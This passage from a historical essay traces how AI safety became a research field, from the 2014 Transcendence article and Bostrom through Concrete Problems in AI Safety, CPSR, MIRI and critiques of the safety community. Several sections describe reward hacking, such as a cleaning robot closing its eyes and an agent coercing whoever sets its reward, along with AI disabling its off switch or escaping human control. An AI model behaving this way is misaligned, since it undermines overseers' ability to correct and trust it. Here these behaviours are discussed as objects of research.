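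In a 2014 article prompted by the film *Transcendence*, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek took up Good and Vinge's idea of an intelligence explosion, though they said it might happen differently than in the film. They wrote that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does. The effects of AI, they argued, would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether anyone could. They compared humanity's lack of preparation to hearing from aliens that they would arrive in a few decades and replying only that it would leave the lights on.

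The comparison assumes too much, because the aliens announce when they are coming and nobody had such a date for superintelligence. But the article's complaint about neglect does not depend on a date. The article found little serious research on the subject outside four non-profit institutes, among them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark, who co-wrote the article, were not neutral observers, since all three advised another of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014). Tegmark had also just helped to found a third, the Future of Life Institute.

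Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that summer, argued for the same concern at book length and became a bestseller. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended the book.

AI researchers were more divided. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in a review that Bostrom exaggerated both how far intelligence could grow and how much power it would bring. He also thought it would be fairly easy to give a machine acceptable morals. He suggested that its designers name some admirable people who had died and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The proposal makes good use of what a clever machine could learn about people, but it doesn't explain how to give the machine the goal of following the instruction, which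 is the difficulty Bostrom's orthogonality thesis raises.

### Puerto Rico, the open letter and Musk's money

The Future of Life Institute brought many of the people in this dispute together in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the institute barred the press and forbade participants to share one another's remarks without permission, so that they would speak freely. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the meeting.

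The participants included Musk, DeepMind's three founders, and two members of the AAAI panel, Thomas Dietterich and Margaret Boden. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015) reported that Musk took the stage on the Sunday to discuss an intelligence explosion. On LessWrong, *Slides online from The Future of AI* celebrated the conference as a sign that concern about AI risk was "going mainstream".

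The open letter that came out of the meeting was much milder than Musk's subject. It became public on 12 January with more than 150 signatures, and thousands more followed. The signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said that AI systems must do what people want them to do. They cited Horvitz's panel as a forerunner. The letter itself did not mention superintelligence, but a twelve-page list of research priorities came with it, covering four areas:

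- verification, or whether engineers built the system correctly
- validity, or whether they built the right system
- security against attackers
- control, or whether people can still fix a system that turns out to be wrong

Parnas had distinguished between the first two areas in 1985. The section on control raised the subject of superintelligence and quoted questions Horvitz had asked about it the year before.

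Tegmark wanted a text that both sides could accept. Etzioni, who had called for a formal First Law of Robotics in 1994, also signed, even though he now thought that news coverage of the dangers was giving AI a bad name. The signatures are therefore good evidence that AI researchers accepted safety as a legitimate subject, but not that they feared superintelligence.

Three days after the letter appeared, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. The institute held an open competition and in July 2015 awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, with added funding from the Open Philanthropy Project. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a centre on AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge under Bostrom. Others went to MIRI, to Russell, and to Dietterich and Manuela Veloso from the AAAI panel. Daniel Weld, Etzioni's co-author in 1994, received money to study how planning programs could take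 ethics into account. University researchers could now get grants to work on the subject, whereas the earlier group at Villa Serbelloni had been unable to get one for a second meeting.

### Dietterich, Horvitz and the sceptics

Horvitz had concluded from the panel that its questions needed more than a year of study. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI, with a report every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) noted that loss of control was a recurrent theme in science fiction and that scientists had raised it too. He wanted researchers to study such fears "even if they are unwarranted", because they might show that the outcomes were impossible or find ways to make them less likely. He also feared that anxiety might slow or stop useful research, and expected delays in using AI in hospitals and cars to do more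 harm than the dangers some people had raised.

In October 2015 he and Dietterich, by then president of the AAAI, published *Rise of Concerns About AI* in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal that had carried CPSR's reply to DARPA thirty years earlier. They urged researchers to concentrate on five nearer dangers:

- programming errors
- cyberattacks, including tampering with the data from which a system learns
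- systems that carry out instructions too literally
- accidents when control passes between a machine and a person
- the effects of automation on jobs and wages

Dietterich and Horvitz illustrated the danger of literal obedience with the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener had in 1960. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles per hour. They thought many stories about uncontrollable superintelligence were variations on this mistake. They proposed machines that work out what people mean and ask when unsure.

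Dietterich and Horvitz doubted that an intelligence explosion could happen, because it conflicted with what computer scientists knew about the limits on algorithms for learning and reasoning. Some problems do take impossibly long on any computer, but nobody has shown that such limits stop machines near the human level, and Dietterich and Horvitz themselves allowed that self-improvement might produce large jumps in ability. They also observed that a system with access to weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being very intelligent. For these reasons they wanted research on loss of control to continue, even if one judged the risk small and distant.

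Andrew Ng was more dismissive of the subject. He had founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and was now chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. He had also been at Asilomar in 2009, so he knew the arguments. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People might have that problem one day, but nobody had landed there yet, and he did not see how anyone could work on it productively. He thought lost jobs deserved the attention instead.

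His strongest point was about usefulness, and the short life of Yudkowsky's 2001 designs supports it. But the comparison with Mars is a weaker argument for waiting. A population grows over generations, which leaves time to respond, while a machine that people cannot correct might give no such warning. AI has also advanced much faster since 2015 than the comparison suggested.

Sceptics could also point to the limits of real robots. Markoff (2015), in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, contrasted the agile machines of *Ex Machina* and *Chappie* with the real ones preparing for a DARPA contest, where several later fell over. The contrast was a good answer to anyone who expected a Terminator, but it had little bearing on software that acts through computer networks.

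### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five problems that machine learning researchers could start running experiments on at once. It was the most influential reply to the complaint that nobody could do useful work on safety. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI, a laboratory that Musk and others had founded six months earlier. The other two were at Stanford and Berkeley.

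They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Many of their examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to choose the actions that bring more of it. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

| Problem | Cause | What the robot might do |
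|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The reward covers only the task | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The robot can earn the reward without doing the task | Close its eyes, if the reward is for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Good judgements of its work are too expensive to obtain often | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Unsafe exploration | Learning by trial and error includes dangerous trials | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
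| Distributional shift | The workplace differs from the training environment | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office |

To prevent side effects, a designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but there are too many things like vases to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version penalizes the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state sᵢ and the starting state s₀. A robot with this penalty would also resist changes people make. If an employee took a cup from her desk, the robot would have a reason to put it back. A better version compares what happens with what would have happened if the robot had stood still. But standing still can also be harmful, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box.

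"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discusses penalising a robot for its potential influence, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plans for the water. One existing measure of influence is based on how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about. It assigns only one bit of influence to a button that cuts off power to a million homes, because the button has only two settings. A robot penalised for influence might also smash a vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

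In reward hacking, an AI system exploits the gap between what its designers want and what they measure. If a robot usually cleans better when it uses more bleach, and its designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. In an earlier hardware experiment, an automatic search for a circuit that could keep time instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. If a person decides the reward, an agent may have a reason to "coerce or harm" that person. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested several partial defences. A limit on the total reward discourages extreme schemes, but does not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Designers could also plant a weakness and stop any agent that exploits it, though a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap.

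Overseeing a cleaning robot is difficult because the best way to judge whether an office is clean is to have someone inspect it for hours. Amodei and colleagues proposed giving the robot the inspector's verdict only occasionally, say after 10 per cent of its attempts, and having it learn which easily checked signs predict that verdict. It might discover that asking "is the room clean?" works well, and later that checking for visible dirt works nearly as well. Hiding dirt under a rug would gain the robot nothing as long as the inspector looks there, because the robot is still judged by the inspector's verdict.

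Researchers had studied safe exploration more than the other problems. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, which works if they know everything that could go wrong. For more complicated jobs, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed learning in simulation, copying human demonstrations, and allowing experiments only where the agent can recover from the worst action. Often a little knowledge is enough to choose the safer option, as when someone who wants to learn about tigers buys a book instead of a tiger.

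Distributional shift is dangerous mainly because a system may not detect that its inputs differ too much from its training data for it to handle them reliably. Suppose that 90 per cent of a speech recogniser's training recordings are quiet and 10 per cent noisy, and that it gets 2 per cent of words wrong in the quiet recordings and 30 per cent in the noisy ones. Its average error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 per cent. In a workshop where half the speech is noisy, the error will be 16 per cent. Engineers can predict this by weighting each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is how common such examples were in training and p* is how common they are in use. Here the weights are about 0.56 for quiet recordings and 5 for noisy ones.

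The method fails for situations that never occurred in training. An office robot that never encountered a pet in training, and tries to wash one with soap, has no examples of pets to reweight. The method also assumes that the same input calls for the same response in training and in the new setting, which nobody can check without correct answers from the new setting.

Amodei and colleagues distanced themselves from Bostrom. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and cited Davis and the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence for the criticism that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. But they also cited MIRI and Bostrom's institute for earlier work on several of the same questions, including shutdown and agents that seize control of their own reward, and one of Musk's grants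 had supported Christiano. They expected their research to help with long-term risks as well as immediate ones. Researchers who disagreed about whether superintelligence was a serious concern could therefore work on the same problems, such as reward hacking.

### Side effects in 1994 and 2016

Amodei and colleagues cited Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper only once, near the end, as an earlier call for work on safety that dealt mainly with classical planning. They did not mention it in their discussion of side effects. They credited the idea of a "low impact" agent to Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute, who had asked for help with the mathematics in 2012. They also compared side effects to the frame problem, which is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described that problem in 1969.

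Both papers address the same kind of accident, in which a machine does what it was told but damages something nobody mentioned. Weld and Etzioni had the user list what the agent must not disturb, and made the list binding. Amodei and colleagues wanted to avoid such lists, so most of their proposals use a general penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. This penalty might protect things nobody thought to list, but it lacks the firm guarantee that Weld and Etzioni's method gives for listed things.

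A softbot freeing disk space under a constraint about backups will not delete a thesis that has not been backed up. If the constraint is replaced with a general penalty that counts changed files, the softbot may well delete the thesis, because deleting one large file changes less than deleting five thousand temporary ones. To avoid this, the penalty would have to measure how much each file matters, which is close to the list its designers were trying to do without. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that the result depends heavily on how one measures distance.

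Amodei and colleagues also faced a harder version of the problem, because they had to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's. Weld and Etzioni had avoided this by assuming that only the agent caused change. Weld and Etzioni's two constraints would still have been useful in 2016. Amodei and colleagues wrote that side effects had received little study, which was true of machine learning but overlooked a good start in planning research.

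### Which year founded the field?

The beginning of modern AI safety could reasonably be dated to any of four years, depending on what one counts. In 2000 the Singularity Institute became the first organisation devoted to the subject, although for its first few years it was trying to build a superintelligence as well as make one safe. In 2014 *Superintelligence* and the article about *Transcendence* brought the subject to a large public. Public attention does not by itself create a field of research, however, and coverage in the *New York Times* in 2009 had not created one.

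There is a stronger case that mainstream AI research took up safety in 2015. In January, leading AI researchers signed an open letter that accepted safety as a legitimate subject, and by the summer dozens of teams had funding to study it. But the letter was general enough that Etzioni and Musk, who disagreed about the dangers of AI, could both sign it, and it left open what the research would consist of.

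If a field is a group of researchers who work on shared problems and build on one another's results, 2016 is the best choice for the year AI safety became one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small environments for testing side effects, reward hacking and related problems. Two standard algorithms learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but failed where that reward left out something the designers cared about. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) a "landmark" and used its five problems to introduce the field. By contrast, few researchers had taken up Weld and Etzioni's earlier call to arms.

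*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* also defined AI safety as the study of long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, a framing that Amodei and colleagues had tried to avoid. Many of the ideas on their list predated 2016, and some came from the institute founded in 2000. But people who disagreed about superintelligence could now test those ideas on the same machines.

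## What became of each group

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) dissolved in 2013. By 2016, when machine learning researchers had a shared list of safety problems, machine ethics had become a small academic specialty, and the Singularity Institute, renamed MIRI, was about to become much richer. The people and money behind these groups moved on to privacy campaigns, arms control, universities and the largest AI companies.

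### CPSR's turn to privacy

CPSR lost much of its purpose when the Cold War ended. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces its decline through archives and interviews. Membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89, with 21 local chapters, then fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. The foundations that had supported CPSR in its early years withdrew, and by 1991 it risked being unable to pay its staff.

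In 1990, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a new and wealthy group that defended civil liberties online, rescued CPSR with a donation of $275,000. It was the largest donation in CPSR's history, but it could be used only for work on civil liberties. CPSR had taken up the subject almost by accident in the mid-1980s, when its newsletter needed more varied articles and received some good ones about civil liberties. After the donation, the subject took up most of one issue of the newsletter and was the topic of the main speech at the annual meeting.

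Some of the founders thought this was a mistake. Terry Winograd complained that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work, and that his own expertise did not help him judge their legal and social arguments. He suggested splitting CPSR in two. Severo Ornstein agreed that computer professionals were not specially qualified to comment on most of these questions. Their objection was sound. Officials had listened to CPSR in the 1980s partly because its members knew how large programs fail, and that knowledge did not help them interpret the Bill of Rights.

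CPSR's newer work on privacy nevertheless outlasted its older work. In 1991 it started a conference called Computers, Freedom and Privacy, which ran until 2015, and received a grant to organise the first meeting of the campaign group Privacy International. In 1994 it helped to launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), led by Marc Rotenberg, who had run CPSR's Washington office. EPIC's launch announcement, *New Privacy Center Established* (1994), gave a contact address at cpsr.org and named the Clipper chip, a government encryption scheme, as a threat to privacy. CPSR's links to these groups are well documented, but the groups did not take over its work on unreliable military computers.

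Doug Schuler, who had posted the call for papers for CPSR's 1987 symposium, announced the organisation's dissolution on 7 May 2013. In the Public Sphere Project notice *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, he wrote that hundreds or thousands of other organisations now worked on the misuse of computers, and that the age of membership organisations was apparently over. He thought AI in battle management and launch on warning were probably still current issues, and that cheap drones definitely were.

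### Lucy Suchman and autonomous weapons

Two weeks earlier, a coalition of non-profit groups had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants an international ban on weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) co-founded the campaign. A list of experts from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) names Lucy Suchman as an ICRAC member. She had co-written CPSR's reply to DARPA in 1985 and, according to ICRAC's *Lucy Suchman*, sat on CPSR's board from 1982 to 1990.

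In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* (2015), Suchman explained why she signed. Under the laws of war, a legitimate human target is an opponent who is engaged in combat and poses an imminent threat. She argued that nobody could specify this precisely enough for a machine to apply it reliably, particularly in wars where soldiers are hard to tell from civilians. She made an exception for targets with distinctive signatures, such as incoming missiles. Her argument resembles CPSR's 1985 argument that nobody can write down all the background knowledge a decision needs.

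She also argued that the laws of war rely on holding somebody responsible for a killing, which becomes difficult if no person decided on it. She thought weapons projects become harder to abandon as governments spend money on them and build other systems around them, so she wanted a ban before that happened. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but have not agreed on a ban.

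The Future of Life Institute, which had held the Puerto Rico conference that January, organised the letter. It also funded Heather Roff, who had helped draft the letter, to study how much control people kept over existing weapons. Her study addressed one of CPSR's oldest questions, although the institute was best known for its concern about superintelligence.

Suchman also links CPSR to AI ethics. Lancaster University's *Professor Lucy Suchman* describes her as a faculty adviser to the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The institute's own *Lucy Suchman* mentions CPSR and the robot arms control committee. Suchman, a CPSR founder, took its argument into two later movements, but this does not show that CPSR started either one.

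### Machine ethics and the later AI ethics community

The machine ethicists never formed a large organisation. They published in journals such as *Ethics and Information Technology* and *Science and Engineering Ethics*, and the Andersons edited the collection *Machine Ethics* in 2011. Philosophers who study robots have met every two years since 2014 at the Robophilosophy conference. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) counts machine ethics among the sources of research on whether machines deserve moral consideration, and finds that researchers on that subject often seemed unaware of one another's work.

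Later projects tried the field's ideas on a much larger scale. The Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, collected 40 million answers from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, then headed by Oren Etzioni, released Delphi, a program trained on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki had proposed in 2005 that machines should learn from what most people find acceptable. Users exposed a weakness in that idea when they found that Delphi would approve of genocide if they added that it made everybody happy.

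Some philosophers also opposed the field. In 2019 Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the usual reasons for giving machines moral reasoning, including preventing harm and improving ethics itself, and found none of them convincing. They thought that a machine that must not hurt people needs to be safe, and that calling it moral adds nothing. This objection is good for a machine with one narrow task, but harder to apply to a chatbot that millions of people ask for advice, because its developers cannot avoid influencing what it says about moral questions. Some companies now train such systems on written principles, combining top-down and bottom-up methods as Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had recommended in 2008. The companies arrived at this approach mainly through research on training language models with human feedback.

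Despite its name, the AI ethics community of the 2010s mostly has other origins. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), Dean, Gilbert and colleagues trace research on fair machine learning to data mining researchers' worries about bias and to older work on bias in computer systems. Interest grew after the news organisation ProPublica investigated racial inequalities in programs that American courts used before trial. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency grew into the conference now called FAccT. Dean and colleagues write that this field and AI safety "lack a common origin".

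Fairness researchers study what happens to people when institutions use a program. A court, for example, might use one to predict who will reoffend. In one group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend, and in another group of 100, only 20 will. In both groups, the program identifies 80 per cent of the future offenders, and two thirds of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 40 per cent, but only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10 per cent. Unless the program is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, these three figures cannot all be equal across the groups.

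A machine ethicist might look for a principle that the program should follow in such a case. Fairness researchers also ask who suffers from its mistakes, who can appeal, and whether a court should use the program at all. Their work is therefore closer to that of Robin Murphy and David Woods, who wanted rules for the people who deploy robots, than to that of the Andersons.

### LessWrong, Oxford and the AI companies

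The Singularity Institute's ideas spread through Overcoming Bias, a blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky shared with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky wrote there from 2006 about reasoning, evolution and AI, and in 2009 his essays became the basis of LessWrong, a forum where anyone could post. The forum attracted people who called themselves rationalists and wanted to correct their own errors of judgement. Many of them came to think that advanced AI was the most important problem in the world.

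The Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, brought similar ideas into a university. It sponsored Overcoming Bias in the blog's early years. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* there, and the institute trained researchers who later worked on AI policy and safety at companies and elsewhere. Its relations with the university's philosophy faculty deteriorated. The faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and it closed on 16 April 2024.

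Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite serious doubts about MIRI's technical research, and in 2020 it awarded MIRI about $7.7 million over two years. The movement's funders also paid for university centres, fellowships and career advice, so a student who became worried about AI could expect to find paid work on it.

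The institute also has links to three of the companies that build the most advanced systems:

- **DeepMind.** Shane Legg, one of its founders, won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch for his work on superintelligence. In 2010 he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Through it they met Peter Thiel, a major donor to the institute, who became one of DeepMind's first investors.
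- **OpenAI.** Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many of its people in general AI and had been critical to the decision to start the company. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board.
- **Anthropic.** Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, among them Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, two of the authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Jaan Tallinn, who had long given money to MIRI, led its first round of investment.

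Altman's remark may have been partly a tease, since Yudkowsky thought OpenAI was making a catastrophe more likely. But people who warned about superintelligence did help to introduce, persuade or pay some of the people now trying to build it. The companies might have existed without this help, since Legg was already working on general AI before he won the prize, and deep learning would have attracted investors anyway.

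### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI spent most of the 2010s on mathematical questions, such as how a program could reason about its own future decisions. In late 2020 its leaders reported that the main research they had started in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 they announced that they no longer expected technical work to succeed in time, and that MIRI would concentrate on policy and on explaining the danger to the public. A small team there now studies how countries could agree to halt the development of superintelligence and check each other's compliance.

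In 2001 Yudkowsky rejected Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, but he later reversed his position. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for a worldwide end to large training runs, with governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt.

He had some reason to change his mind about bans, since the most capable systems now need data centres that governments can find. But his old objection, that cheaper computing would eventually defeat a ban, remains. If better methods steadily reduce the number of chips needed, a ban would have to become stricter every year.

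### An epistemic community

In 2023 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that effective altruists, rationalists and researchers on existential risk had merged into an "epistemic community", a network of people who share beliefs about which problems matter and what counts as knowledge about them. They examined four of its activities:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- AI safety research
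- prize competitions

These activities reinforce one another. A newcomer may read a forecast on a forum, get career advice from people who accept it, and win a prize or a grant from donors who share their concerns. The forum may then discuss the newcomer's research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) draws on this account and describes the community as insular, with its own vocabulary and overlapping sources of money, and says it developed mainly outside universities.

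The qualitative study by Ahmed and colleagues explains how the community recruits people and keeps its ideas in circulation, but it does not measure what share of safety researchers belong to that community. Every research field also has its own jargon, funders and prizes. These become a problem when the people who judge the work all share the assumption that a critic wants to question. CPSR had less money but faced harder critics, because it had to defend its claims to Pentagon officials and computer scientists who disagreed with it.

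### The distance between safety and ethics research

In December 2025, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how rarely people in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They selected those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both.

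They then drew a network connecting authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Their main measure was homophily, the share of connections that join two people of the same kind. It was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors.

The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a connection between the fields lowers both separate figures but counts only once in the overall one. The three figures are consistent if, out of every 100 connections, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. That puts about 83 of the 100 within one field, compared with only about 51 if the same authors had chosen partners without regard to field. The fields were therefore separated, though far from completely.

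It may also be smaller than the headline suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields, but the three figures do not allow for a third group. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably either assigned each of these authors to one side or left them out of the calculation, which would remove the people who connect the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also found that most connections between the two fields run through a few authors. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The 5 per cent of authors with the most connections accounted for 88.1 per cent of these chains, and the top 1 per cent for 58.0 per cent. They concluded that contact between the fields is fragile.

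Their own comparison weakens this conclusion. When they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" to authors at random, the top 5 per cent still accounted for 86.4 per cent of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few senior researchers write papers with many people, and little of it is specific to safety and ethics. They also reported that the share of the top 1 per cent fell to zero once they removed the 100 best-connected authors, but the top 1 per cent is only about 46 people, all of whom were among the 100 removed.

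A third measure is more convincing. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were assigned at random. But co-authorship doesn't measure who reads whom, and the study left out journals, company reports and preprints, where much safety research appears.

Roytburg and Miller trace the divide to two complaints. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is already harming. Safety researchers say that demands for justice are often too vague to build into a system. The first complaint is about priorities, and more money for both fields would ease it. The second is weaker than it sounds because fairness researchers have exact definitions. The hard part is choosing between definitions that conflict.

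### The argument about eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the movement to build general AI, including the part concerned with safety, grew out of a set of ideologies with roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They named the set TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is a vision of people spreading through space and merging with technology, and longtermism is the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. In their account, these movements inherited the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence and their hope of producing a superior kind of being.

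The groups' memberships overlapped. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both been on the Extropians' mailing list, and effective altruists later funded the work of both. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the list in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

In 2026, Silva and Oduro built on this charge and on the work of the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one type of person, the white middle-class man, as if he were all of humanity. They reasoned that if safety researchers did the same, research on harm to Black people would remain outside the field even as the field grew. They had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and checked samples with a second model and by hand.

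Silva and Oduro found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), when they slightly outnumbered ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers over the whole period, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

Part of this result follows from their definitions. They adopted the narrow meaning of safety that AI companies use, and under their rules, a paper on social bias in language models usually counted as ethics. They acknowledged this and added a measure that does not depend on the classification. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Their best examples are papers showing that filters against toxic language work badly for speakers of African American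 English. These filters are safety measures that harm people, but the papers describe the harm as a matter of ethics.

These figures are good evidence of neglect but not of its cause. Most of the safety papers test or examine models, and 37 per cent of them describe no harm, so a field of engineers might overlook race even if it had inherited nothing from eugenics. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or the control of AI systems. If the founders' beliefs determined what safety researchers publish, there would probably be many more papers on catastrophe, although some of that work appears outside conferences.

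The main reply to Gebru and Torres is that an argument is not refuted by showing that its supporters belong to the same groups. Whether an AI would have a reason to disable its off switch depends on its goals and abilities, not on who first worked it out. Many people also came to the subject by other routes. Norbert Wiener wrote about machines with badly chosen purposes decades before the Extropians existed. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni started from software that might delete files, and Stuart Russell came from mainstream AI research. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, who has called AI replacing humans a more serious threat than bias, but he came to the subject from a career in neural networks.

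The history of a movement can still help explain its priorities. Donors who care most about extinction will probably fund more research on it, and people outside the field may reasonably ask who chose that priority. Gebru and Torres also argued, on grounds that do not depend on the movement's origins, that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. David Parnas had said something similar about missile defence software in 1985.

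### Who does the work in 2026

Most of the groups that began this work no longer lead it. The companies that build the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams, with access to systems that outsiders often cannot examine in full. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some of those systems. Independent organisations such as METR and Palisade run evaluations and investigate failures, and university researchers study subjects ranging from the inner workings of neural networks to law.

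The companies' published safety rules show which of the older concerns they have adopted. According to Silva and Oduro, these rules mostly call for extra safeguards when a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks, or might escape human control. Few set a threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA's rules are one exception and send cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination to an ethics committee. Cohere's rules cover discriminatory results in ordinary use.

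## How much of this work did fiction cause?

Judging by the records of the eight cases, fiction gave some researchers a problem or an audience, and occasionally a reason to start, but most of the work came from machines that people were already building or from arguments that don't depend on fiction. Jones and Vinge wrote about machines escaping human control decades before AI companies wrote rules for models that might do so, but that order of events doesn't prove that fiction caused the research.

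### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Fear | Fiction that the people involved cited | Link | Work produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* and computer security, 1983–84 | An intruder or a fault starts a nuclear war | *WarGames*, in later accounts but not in the early draft of the directive | Prompt | NSDD-145 |
| Military AI, 1983–87 | Computers fail in unforeseen situations and officials trust them anyway | Only a joke about R2-D2 | None found | CPSR's reply to DARPA, Parnas's essays, the RISKS Forum |
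| The Three Laws as a research problem, 1983–2001 | A machine does damage while following orders | Asimov's robot stories | Source of a problem | Clarke's critique, constraints for software agents, Gordon's proofs |
| Vinge's singularity, 1981–2000 | Machines outstrip people, who can no longer predict or control them | Vinge's own stories, *Dune* | Source of a problem | The 1993 paper and the debate about bans and confinement |
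| The Singularity Institute, 1996–2004 | A superintelligence pursues a badly chosen goal | *True Names*, *Diaspora*, "With Folded Hands" | Prompt for the founder, source of a problem | *Creating Friendly AI*, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* |
| *I, Robot* and machine ethics, 2004–10 | Robots apply simple rules with bad results | *I, Robot*, "The Bicentennial Man" | Occasion for publicity, thing argued against | "3 Laws Unsafe", the medical adviser, Murphy and Woods's laws |
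| AI without malice, 2002–14 | A machine does harm in pursuit of a harmless goal | *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* | Thing argued against | Omohundro's drives, Bostrom's two theses |
| Mainstream AI research, 2008–16 | Accidents soon, loss of control later | Stories about escaping robots, *Transcendence* | Occasion for publicity, partial prompt for the AAAI panel | The panel, the 2015 letter and grants, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |

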